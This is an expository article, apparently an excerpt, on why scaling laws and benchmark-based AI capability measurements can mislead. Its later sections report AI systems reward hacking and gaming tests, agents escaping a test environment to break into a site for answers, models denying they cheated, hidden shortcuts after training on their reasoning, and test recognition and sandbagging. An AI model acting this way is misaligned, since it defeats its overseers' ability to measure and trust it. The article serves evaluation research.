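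Hinting is a form of linking, because the easy versions stand in for the original benchmark. It depends on the assumption that a given amount of help replaces the same amount of computation at every level of ability, which was roughly true of the models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested. They have not applied the method to safety evaluations. It also needs a verified, readable solution to every problem, and they expect such problems to become harder to write as models improve.

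### Training settings as a hidden property

Before training a model, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. The formula for loss has no term for these settings, so they are a hidden property if they matter more in small models than in large ones.

Extrapolating from small models has already misled developers once. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws and concluded that extra computation should go mainly into larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model size and training data should grow equally. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the exponents relating model size to computation as 0.73 and 0.50, respectively. With a hundred times more computation, a developer following the first rule would make the model 29 times larger and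 train it on only 3.5 times as much text, while one following the second would multiply both by ten. The first rule led to a generation of large models with too little training data. Later researchers traced the disagreement mainly to details of method, such as how each group counted parameters and tuned its settings, which distort results from small models the most.

Lourie and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of tuning directly. They fitted the law on models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. At each size, they trained models with randomly chosen settings and kept the best results. With 4 choices of settings per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one. With 64, the law appeared but gave weak forecasts, and with 256 its forecasts were accurate.

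Good settings are rarer in small models. About 7.9% of random settings came close to the best achievable loss in models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. The small models then look worse than they need to, and part of the apparent benefit of size comes from easier tuning.

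Lourie and colleagues conclude from this that scaling laws hold even below about 100 million parameters, and that many researchers thought otherwise because poor tuning had hidden them. A thorough hyperparameter search is also practical at that size. By their estimate, one run of a one-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 65,536 runs of a 4-million-parameter model.

They also warn about numerical forecasts. They fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimates of the floor, ε, varied greatly.

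The earlier example shows why. The losses 2.5, 2.1 and 1.9 fall by 0.4 and then by 0.2. If each fall is half the one before, the remaining falls add up to 0.2 and the floor is 1.7. If the last measurement were 1.91 instead of 1.90, the same calculation would give a floor of 1.74, so an error of 0.01 in the loss becomes an error of 0.04 in the floor. If the three models were on the same curve but only ten times apart in computation instead of a hundred, an error of 0.01 in the last loss would move the floor by 0.10, which is half the improvement from the last hundredfold increase in the original example. Zhao and Ren describe the same problem more generally, noting that real loss curves bend away from a single power law and that fits to a narrow range of small models turn noise into large forecasting errors.

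Assumptions about the floor can even change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models, which differ in where they rescale the signals passing through the network. Pre-norm, which rescales before each step, did better at every size where they trusted the law. When they extrapolated with a separate floor for each version, the other version eventually overtook pre-norm, but with a common floor pre-norm stayed ahead. Developers had already settled on pre-norm after several years of experience and a theoretical analysis. Lourie and colleagues also favour it, partly because it was easier to tune.

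Their optimism is therefore justified for choosing between designs, where a researcher can rely on results close to the data and on signs such as ease of tuning. It is not justified for calculating a frontier model's loss from models of 34 million parameters. The accurate numerical forecasts came from work that used more computation. Farseer's fit included models of several billion parameters, and Delphi's forecast covered a gap of only 300 times in computation.

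### Training data as a hidden property

The second curve, from loss to ability, also has a hidden dependence, in this case on the pretraining data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints and found that changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, while changing the model size, optimisation settings, tokeniser or even the basic architecture had little effect.

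The table shows three of their models, which have the same architecture and 417 million parameters but were trained on different text. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, C4 is a general collection of web pages, and The Pile mixes many kinds of source. Task loss is the model's loss on the correct answer to a question. MMLU consists of exam questions, and PIQA tests practical knowledge of everyday objects.

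| Training text | Average loss on general text | Average task loss | Loss on MMLU | Loss on PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 3.76 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 4.18 |

The first two models have the same loss on general text, but their task losses differ by 0.74. Most of that gap comes from MMLU, and the C4 model is slightly better on PIQA. The third model has the lowest loss on general text but does worse on the tasks than the first. A curve calibrated on models trained on C4 would therefore underestimate a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, at least by this measure. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured task loss rather than the share of correct answers, so the table does not show how much the scores would differ.

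The text used to measure the loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on C4 with models trained on another collection, RedPajama, using a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did when they measured it on computer code.

A laboratory can keep this property constant by training its small models on the same mixture of text as the large one. Earlier models are a less reliable guide, because a developer may have changed the training data since. Even Delphi's forecasters could not avoid the problem entirely, because their small models scored at chance on the tasks and they had to take the curve relating loss to scores from other developers' models.

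Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, give some idea of how large the errors can be when a law fitted to one model family is applied to another. They fitted a law for three kinds of task on versions of two Llama 2 models and applied it to five other models. For the largest Llama 2 model, which used about five times as much computation as the larger fitted model, the errors were at most 3 percentage points. For the four models from other families, 10 of the 12 errors were below 7 points, one was 10 and one was 26. The 26-point error was for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that scored far better on common-sense questions than the law predicted. Gemma-2-2B used less computation than either fitted model, so extrapolation to larger scales cannot explain the error.

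These families differ in more than their data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of data. Post-training adds another difference. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that it can leave models with similar training computation far apart in ability.

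## How frontier models differ from the models used for calibration

Models have hidden properties besides their training data and tuning. Much of what separates today's frontier models from older ones is introduced after pretraining or during the test itself. Some of these differences change what a model can do with a given amount of training computation, which can make forecasts and thresholds based on computation unreliable. Others change a model's score without changing its ability, so equal scores may not indicate equal ability.

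### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. This is easiest when a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or code that has to pass tests. Evaluators also favour such tasks for benchmarks, because they want to mark thousands of answers with little effort. Models trained this way are therefore likely to improve most on the kinds of task that evaluators use.

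*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* measures how much the relationship between training computation and scores has changed. The researchers used about 5,000 existing results on six benchmarks and evaluated about 2,400 more models themselves. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. The calibration carried over on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. It also held on most benchmarks for the models the researchers evaluated themselves, some released as late as March 2026.

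Difficult competition mathematics was the main exception. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions that depend more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Anyone who used the early models to judge what a model of that size could do in mathematics would have underestimated it by about 90 percentage points.

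These figures reflect every improvement in training over the period, so they do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They suggest that post-training matters much more for some skills than for others. Before post-training, models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it in mathematics and in following instructions.

A higher mathematics score is a bias only if people read it as a measure of general ability rather than mathematical ability. Whether education biased Meredith's test of information likewise depended on what the test was for. Developers know how much reinforcement learning a model has had and on which tasks, but outsiders usually don't. Outsiders can fit a new boundary when they notice that new models exceed the old one too often, but this corrects the scale only after those models exist.

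### Computation spent on the answer

A model can also score higher without further training if it gets more computation while answering. It can write out longer reasoning first, or make several attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use the standard formula for repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

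1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would almost always record a failure.

The average score on one attempt does not determine how much extra attempts will help. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a benchmark, while another always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 10% on a single attempt. With ten attempts at each problem, the first scores about 65% and the second still scores 10%.

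Kazdan and colleagues therefore estimate how the chance of success varies from problem to problem, and they use most of their attempts on the hardest problems. They checked their forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem, and their method matched or beat earlier methods in every comparison. So a test with few attempts can predict the result of a test with many, provided the attempts are independent. The method does not cover a model that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again, which is how many AI agents work.

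In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that scores in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity all rose when models were allowed more computation to answer. The flyingpenguin blog post *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* argues from this that a benchmark score is a product of the test procedure rather than a constant of the model. That criticism is fair when a score is published without its conditions, but evaluators choose the allowance, so they can record it, give old and new models the same one, and publish scores for several allowances. This makes answering-time computation easier to correct for than most hidden properties. To set a safety threshold, evaluators would also have to estimate how much computation a determined attacker would buy.

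### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model's best performance. They write prompts, supply tools and connect the model to a harness, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. Poor elicitation makes a score too low. This is a particular risk for new models, because evaluators have had little time with them and built their harnesses around older ones. Evaluators can also overestimate a new model's lead if they run it in a better harness than its predecessors had, because part of the apparent lead then comes from the harness.

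Even developers are unsure how well they elicit their own models' capabilities. In a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic (2025) wrote: "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." Outside evaluators depend partly on the developer's help. When the nonprofit research group METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

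Evaluators can record the prompts and tools, but they cannot directly measure how far a score falls below the best result any method could get from the model, because they do not know that best result. The shortfall can be large, since models in Snell and colleagues' experiments scored at chance on some tasks with a few examples in the prompt but succeeded at them after fine-tuning. Using one harness for every model makes the conditions equal but does not solve the problem. The harness may suit one developer's models better than another's, and equating requires that no test-taker have a reason to prefer one version of the test.

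### Test questions and their relatives in the training data

If a model's training text contains the test questions, the model can reproduce answers that it could not have worked out. This is contamination, and it makes the score too high. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* includes a test for it on frontier models that compares two mathematics benchmarks. One is AIME 2025, a set of competition problems that became public on 6 February 2025. The other is MATH-500, which is older than every model in the comparison. Models released before 6 February could not have trained on the AIME problems, but later ones could. The researchers fitted

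log-odds of AIME score = α + β × (log-odds of MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after AIME, otherwise 0)

A positive γ means that the later models do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across the 90 results in the range of MATH-500 scores that both groups shared, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The researchers found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated AIME scores, though they could not rule out a modest effect.

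This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison uses MATH-500 as an anchor and has the same weakness as any anchored comparison. If later models had also seen more of the MATH-500 problems, both scores would be inflated and γ would reflect only part of the effect. A positive γ could also have a cause other than exposure to the test questions, such as more training on competition problems in general. Evaluators can get clearer evidence by writing new questions after a model's training ends, or by comparing public tasks with private ones, as METR has done.

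Training on questions similar to those on the test is harder to detect, and harder to call cheating. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human before METR predicts that a model's chance of completing it will fall below half. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Descriptions of the tasks are public, and many are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning projects. A developer could buy or generate practice material on those subjects and lengthen its model's horizon without access to the tasks themselves. The post does not accuse anyone of doing this to improve the measurement. Developers want models that are good at these subjects anyway, so they may lengthen the horizon unintentionally.

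Developers train models towards what evaluators test, so the difference between the old models and the new can grow while people are using the scale. A correction based on one generation may then be too small for the next. Astronomers do not have this problem, because stars do not change in response to being measured, so one good measurement of the zero point could correct every distance that depended on it. Benchmark scores are also likely to overstate a new model's ability, because training towards a benchmark usually raises the score by more than the wider ability. Some of the gain is real, however. A model that has practised on hacking contests has probably become better at hacking, which is what matters for a safety evaluation.

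### Scoring by exploiting the test

Sometimes the easiest way for a model to score well is to exploit the scoring method. For example, a model asked to write a fast program might tamper with the timer instead. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

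Undetected hacking makes a score too high, but detecting it does not restore the correct score. METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on its usual harness, and the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how the group counted those attempts. R&D World reported the three results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
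|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Whether the attempts should count as failures or successes depends on whether the model could have done those tasks honestly. Leaving them out avoids that question, but Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that it also discards data from some of the most informative tasks. The choice also affects rankings, since the usual rule put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

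Reward hacking is partly a consequence of reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models on varied coding and non-coding tasks and found that all of them exploited flaws in the instructions or marking. Training for reasoning by reinforcement learning raised the rate substantially. If an evaluation were calibrated on models from before such training, reward hacking would therefore be much more common in the frontier models than in the models used for calibration.

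The hacking rate does not always rise with each generation, though. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's newest model had the lowest rate, about five months after GPT-5.6 Sol set the record in METR's test. The two tests used different tasks, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. But models of the same period differ so much that evaluators have to measure hacking in each model and cannot correct for it by release date.

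Reward hacking is difficult to measure. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two methods the group used on OpenAI's o3. On tasks with open-ended scores, METR read the runs with suspiciously high scores. Where it found hacking, it then read every run on the same kind of task and found many more attempts, because most failed hacks do not produce a high score. On tasks where the score could not exceed 1, high scores were not a warning sign, so METR used another AI model to look for suspicious runs. Both methods flagged many runs with no hacking.

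Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute found cheating on cybersecurity tasks in all five frontier models it tested, and that most did not admit it when asked.

A more reliable approach is to plant exploitable flaws. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds them to programming tasks in such a way that a program can detect whether a model has used them. This provides the cases with known answers that calibration requires. However, the measured rate applies only to planted flaws, and a model may find others or treat the planted ones differently.

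### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators can search it for signs of hacking. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the models' reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking cases. An evaluator could use that figure to estimate another model's total number of hacks from the number it mentions, but the estimate would hold only if that model mentioned its hacks equally often.

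In October 2026 Google described a case in which training changed how often a model took shortcuts without mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect of such a penalty, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that are typical of hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

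An evaluator who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that hacking had become much rarer, although it had become more common. Counting the shortcuts the model mentioned, instead of the terms it used, would have been less misleading but still biased, because the model mentioned 88.8% of its shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. A correction calibrated at the start would therefore have given only about 72% of the true number at the end.

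The constants in the earlier model of a reading had changed, so more data from the start of training could not have helped. Google could detect the change because it could also check the solutions themselves, which the penalty did not directly affect. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The size of the effect in a frontier model is uncertain because the run was small, and applying its figures to a production model would itself be an extrapolation.

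Other developers have made the same kind of mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concludes that people now have somewhat less reason to trust the written reasoning of the affected models, and credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding the problem. A developer that notices such an accident can record it, but an outsider comparing the reasoning of two companies' models cannot tell which model's reasoning was altered by training.

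Cheng describes a related property of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can control what it writes in its reasoning more than any other current model can. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist.

### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may recognize that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use, which would lead evaluators to think it safer than it is. It may also deliberately perform below its ability, which would lead them to underestimate what it can do. Both errors make a dangerous model look less dangerous, whereas contamination and undetected hacking make a model look more able. These opposing errors could partly cancel in a single score, as Wilson's two corrections did, but the score would still be unreliable.

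Developers and evaluators treat this as a practical concern. In its February progress report, METR (2026) warned that capable models may moderate their performance in evaluations, and described improvements to its automatic monitors for deliberate underperformance. Google examined test recognition and deliberate underperformance when it assessed whether Gemini 4 Argon could help people make chemical or biological weapons. In March 2026, Anthropic published a study of how test recognition had affected Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches.

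Anthropic's 2025 pilot report gave its models' "limited capability for subtle reasoning about evaluation" as one reason for thinking that deception had not distorted the results. That argument may have been sound for the models of the time, but it gets weaker as models improve. The same limitation also means that weaker models cannot be used to work out a correction. If none of them can recognise a test and adjust to it, the hidden property is zero throughout the calibration population, and data from that population cannot show how strongly that property affects the score.

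Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test. This fails if the model recognises the test without mentioning it, and Google's accident shows that training can make written reasoning less informative. Evaluators can also compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use, but this works better for conduct than for dangerous abilities, because developers hope nobody will use those abilities outside a test.

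## Joining many benchmarks into one capability scale

A benchmark distinguishes between models only over a limited range of ability, because models below that range all score near zero and models above it all score near 100%. New models usually reach the upper end within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single benchmark can follow progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range by joining easy and hard benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method and its researchers helped write it, but the index belongs to Epoch AI.

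Epoch AI has no independent measure of general ability against which to calibrate the index, so it has to link benchmarks to one another and assume how scores depend on ability.

### From scores to a single number

The index adapts item response theory by treating each benchmark as if it were one test question. In its "Rosetta Stone" paper of December 2025, Epoch AI gives the formula as

score = σ(α(C − D))

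Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's steepness. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, an S-shape that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The formula can also be written as

log-odds of the score = α(C − D)

so each extra unit of capability adds the same amount, α, to the log-odds, whether the model is weak or strong.

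Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the steepness with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points on the capability scale to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better, but over a narrower range.

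A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. The scores don't determine the zero point or the unit, because adding 10 to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI fixes both by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026 it adopted a Bayesian method, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This method gives a range of plausible values for each model but keeps the same curve. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

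Item response theory ordinarily uses the answers to individual questions, but Epoch AI uses one average score per benchmark because many benchmarks have no more detailed results available. This makes each benchmark's weight in the fit somewhat arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any data.

### A link between two mathematics benchmarks

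Three models from Epoch AI's data show how benchmarks can be joined into one scale. GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, is now too easy for the best models. OTIS Mock AIME contains much harder competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B (2023) | 70% | no score |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 91% | 7% |
| o3 at its high setting (2025) | no score | 84% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that both benchmarks have a steepness of 1 and that GSM8K has a difficulty of 0. A model's capability is then the log-odds of its GSM8K score, which is 0.85 for Llama 2-70B and 2.31 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini's score of 7% on the harder test has log-odds of −2.59, so the test's difficulty is 2.31 + 2.59 = 4.90. o3's score on the harder test has log-odds of 1.66, so its capability is 4.90 + 1.66 = 6.56. That is 5.7 units above Llama 2-70B, although the two models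 have no test in common.

GPT-4o mini has the same role here as the long-period variables of Omega Centauri in Shapley's curve, and the link is sound only if its ability counts equally on both tests. Suppose it had practised on problems like those in GSM8K and would otherwise have scored 85%. Its capability would then be 1.73, and the link would have placed the harder test, o3 and every other model that depends on it about 0.6 units too high.

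The choice of linking model also affects the result. The original GPT-4 scored 92% and 1% on the two tests. Using it as the link would put o3 at 8.70, more than two units higher. GPT-4's scores lie near the ends of the curve, where a few percentage points change the log-odds a lot.

Epoch AI's actual fit is less fragile because it combines many models and estimates each benchmark's steepness. The version in the "Rosetta Stone" paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, but that is only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

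### Evidence for the scale

The formula reproduces the scores fairly well. Epoch AI reports an R² of 0.86, so it accounts for 86% of the variation in scores. The typical error is about ten percentage points. The rankings also broadly match users' experience of the models. When the researchers left out random groups of benchmarks, the median estimate of the rate of progress hardly changed, at 0.54 of the paper's original units a year compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

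Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks from the same field (0.79). The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, but this is less impressive because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

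The range of release dates also raises these correlations. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so scores on benchmarks that cover both will correlate even if the benchmarks measure different skills. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a harder test of the single scale.

The best evidence for the index comes from a quantity outside it, the time horizon measured by METR. The researchers used about 60% of the models METR measured to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the rest with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for individual benchmarks was 0.62. The index also implies that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which is broadly consistent with earlier estimates. This agreement adds little evidence, because the estimates from different model families ranged from no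 reduction to a fiftyfold one.

### One dimension of ability

A single capability score works only if models that are better at one thing are generally better at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested this by looking for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that explain the most variation. One sum, with positive weights on all its main benchmarks, explained about half. Another, of borderline significance, was high for models that are good at operating computers but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second sum were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

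The analysis gives two possible reasons for the large common component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything they do, or developers may work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Past scores look much the same in either case. But in the second case, a developer could improve only coding in a new model, and the index would then misrepresent the model's other abilities.

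Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the common component may be mostly a proxy for model size. Similarly, height, vocabulary and running speed rise together in children aged 4 to 16 because all three depend on age. In Kearns's alternative, size influences several separate abilities, which in turn influence the scores. This approach predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than a method that extracts abilities from the scores without separating out size. Researchers also disagree about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three with another that found only one.

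Even if a general ability exists, the index may not measure the skill that matters for a particular decision. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI. It also publishes mathematics and software versions, but rescales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether one field has progressed faster over the long run.

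### People and models on one index

The assumption of a single dimension fails more clearly when the scale includes people. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to the data as if they were models, using scores from published studies. Average people scored 77% on ARC-AGI, and three volunteers scored 100% on a visual test of simple physics. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly below chance. Experts in the relevant fields scored 70% in one study and 81% in another.

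Many models do the reverse, answering expert science questions well and failing visual puzzles that most people find easy. The formula cannot represent this. If a person beats a model on the puzzles but loses to it on the science questions, each would need a higher C than the other. Changing the difficulty or steepness of either benchmark does not remove the contradiction, nor does replacing the logistic curve, as long as higher capability means a higher expected score. In test theory terms, the puzzles and the science questions show differential item functioning between people and models.

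With all the benchmarks included, the Lab's fit ranked average people above experts. It then removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and visual reasoning that people find easy, and got the expected order:

| Group | Estimated capability, in the paper's original units |
|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Educated people from other fields | 1.54 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 |
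| Committees of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

On this narrower scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the experts. But the Lab had removed the tests on which people and models differ most, so the sensible ranking that resulted is not evidence that capability has a single dimension. The result applies to technical and scientific tests, and each human group typically had only two to four scores.

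Missing data explains some of the original anomaly. Average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people, while the educated non-experts had mostly taken hard science tests. When the Lab assumed that anyone with more education would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, but average people still came out higher than they should have. More complete testing might therefore put the human groups in the right order, but it could not rank a person against a model when the person scores higher on one benchmark and the model scores higher on another.

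### Where the intervals come from

According to Epoch AI, the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The scores alone cannot establish this. Suppose three successive models have capabilities (C) of 1, 2 and 3. Replacing each C with e^C gives about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. If the formula is also changed to take the logarithm of the new number first, every predicted score stays the same, but progress that was steady on the old scale accelerates on the new one. The only reason to prefer the old scale is the decision to use the logistic curve.

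"Rosetta Stone" also reports that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, with an R² of 0.87, fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve. A rise from 80% to 90% represents twice as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 60% on the logistic curve, but the same gain on the straight line.

The index also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. This assumption lets the scores determine the intervals across the whole scale. Without it, they would determine only the order of the models. There is good reason to expect the shapes to differ. In the earlier example, answers earn credit only if all ten tokens are right. The table counts each token as a step and compares a benchmark of single steps with one of ten-step problems.

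| Model | Single-step score | Its log-odds | Ten-step score | Its log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.0 | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| Second | 80% | 1.4 | 11% | −2.1 |
| Third | 95% | 2.9 | 60% | 0.4 |

On the single-step benchmark, the two improvements are nearly equal, at 1.4 and 1.6. On the ten-step benchmark they are 4.8 and 2.5, so progress seems to slow by about half. Changing the steepness can't make the benchmarks agree, because it multiplies both improvements by the same factor.

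An extra point on the index multiplies the odds of success by different factors on different benchmarks, because some benchmarks are steeper than others. Ten extra points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. If all benchmarks were equally steep, each point would multiply the odds by the same factor on every test, much as a given lead in chess ratings means the same odds of winning against any opponent. That would give log-odds a practical meaning, but the unit would still describe success on tests, and wider ability might not rise in proportion.

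### Benchmarks across model generations

The formula gives each benchmark one difficulty for all models, so it cannot account for training that makes a benchmark easier for newer models. In a possible example from Epoch AI's data, Falcon-40B (March 2023) and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B (September 2024) have almost the same ECI, 104.4 and 104.2, but Falcon scored 25% on GSM8K and Qwen scored 66%. This pair is an extreme case, and differences in how the models were tested may explain part of the gap, but a GSM8K score does not seem to indicate the same general capability in both models.

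The index gives some protection here, because the newer model's results on other benchmarks keep its overall number down, but it gives no protection against a change that makes all the benchmarks easier at once. As with Wallin and Huang's shifted test items, a general rise in ability would produce the same scores as a general fall in difficulty.

Epoch AI looked for one sign of such a change by comparing recent benchmarks that leading developers had publicised with others they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicised set, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that developers have not greatly inflated the index by focusing on the benchmarks they advertise. The comparison cannot detect training on coding or mathematics in general, which would raise scores on both sets. Epoch AI also sees some evidence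 that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far these models trail closed ones.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It reports a similar change in METR's time horizons, which started growing 40% faster in October 2024. Its further analysis found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Whether the acceleration is real matters in practice because Anthropic uses AECI, its internal version of the index, as a trigger for extra safeguards.

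A change in the tests could have affected all the measures, so their agreement is not necessarily confirmation. Suppose models' knowledge grows steadily by 1 unit a year and their reasoning by 2. An index that relies on knowledge tests until 2024 and on reasoning tests afterwards will show the rate of progress doubling, although neither ability has accelerated.

The ECI went through a change of this kind. More than half of the benchmarks in the "Rosetta Stone" paper came out in 2024 or later. The older ones are mostly short questions on common sense, reading and school subjects, while many of the newer ones involve programming or long tasks on a computer. Benchmark writers have to design tests around current models, since a test that every model passes or every model fails is of little use. They therefore began to test multi-step reasoning in the same years that developers began to train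 for it.

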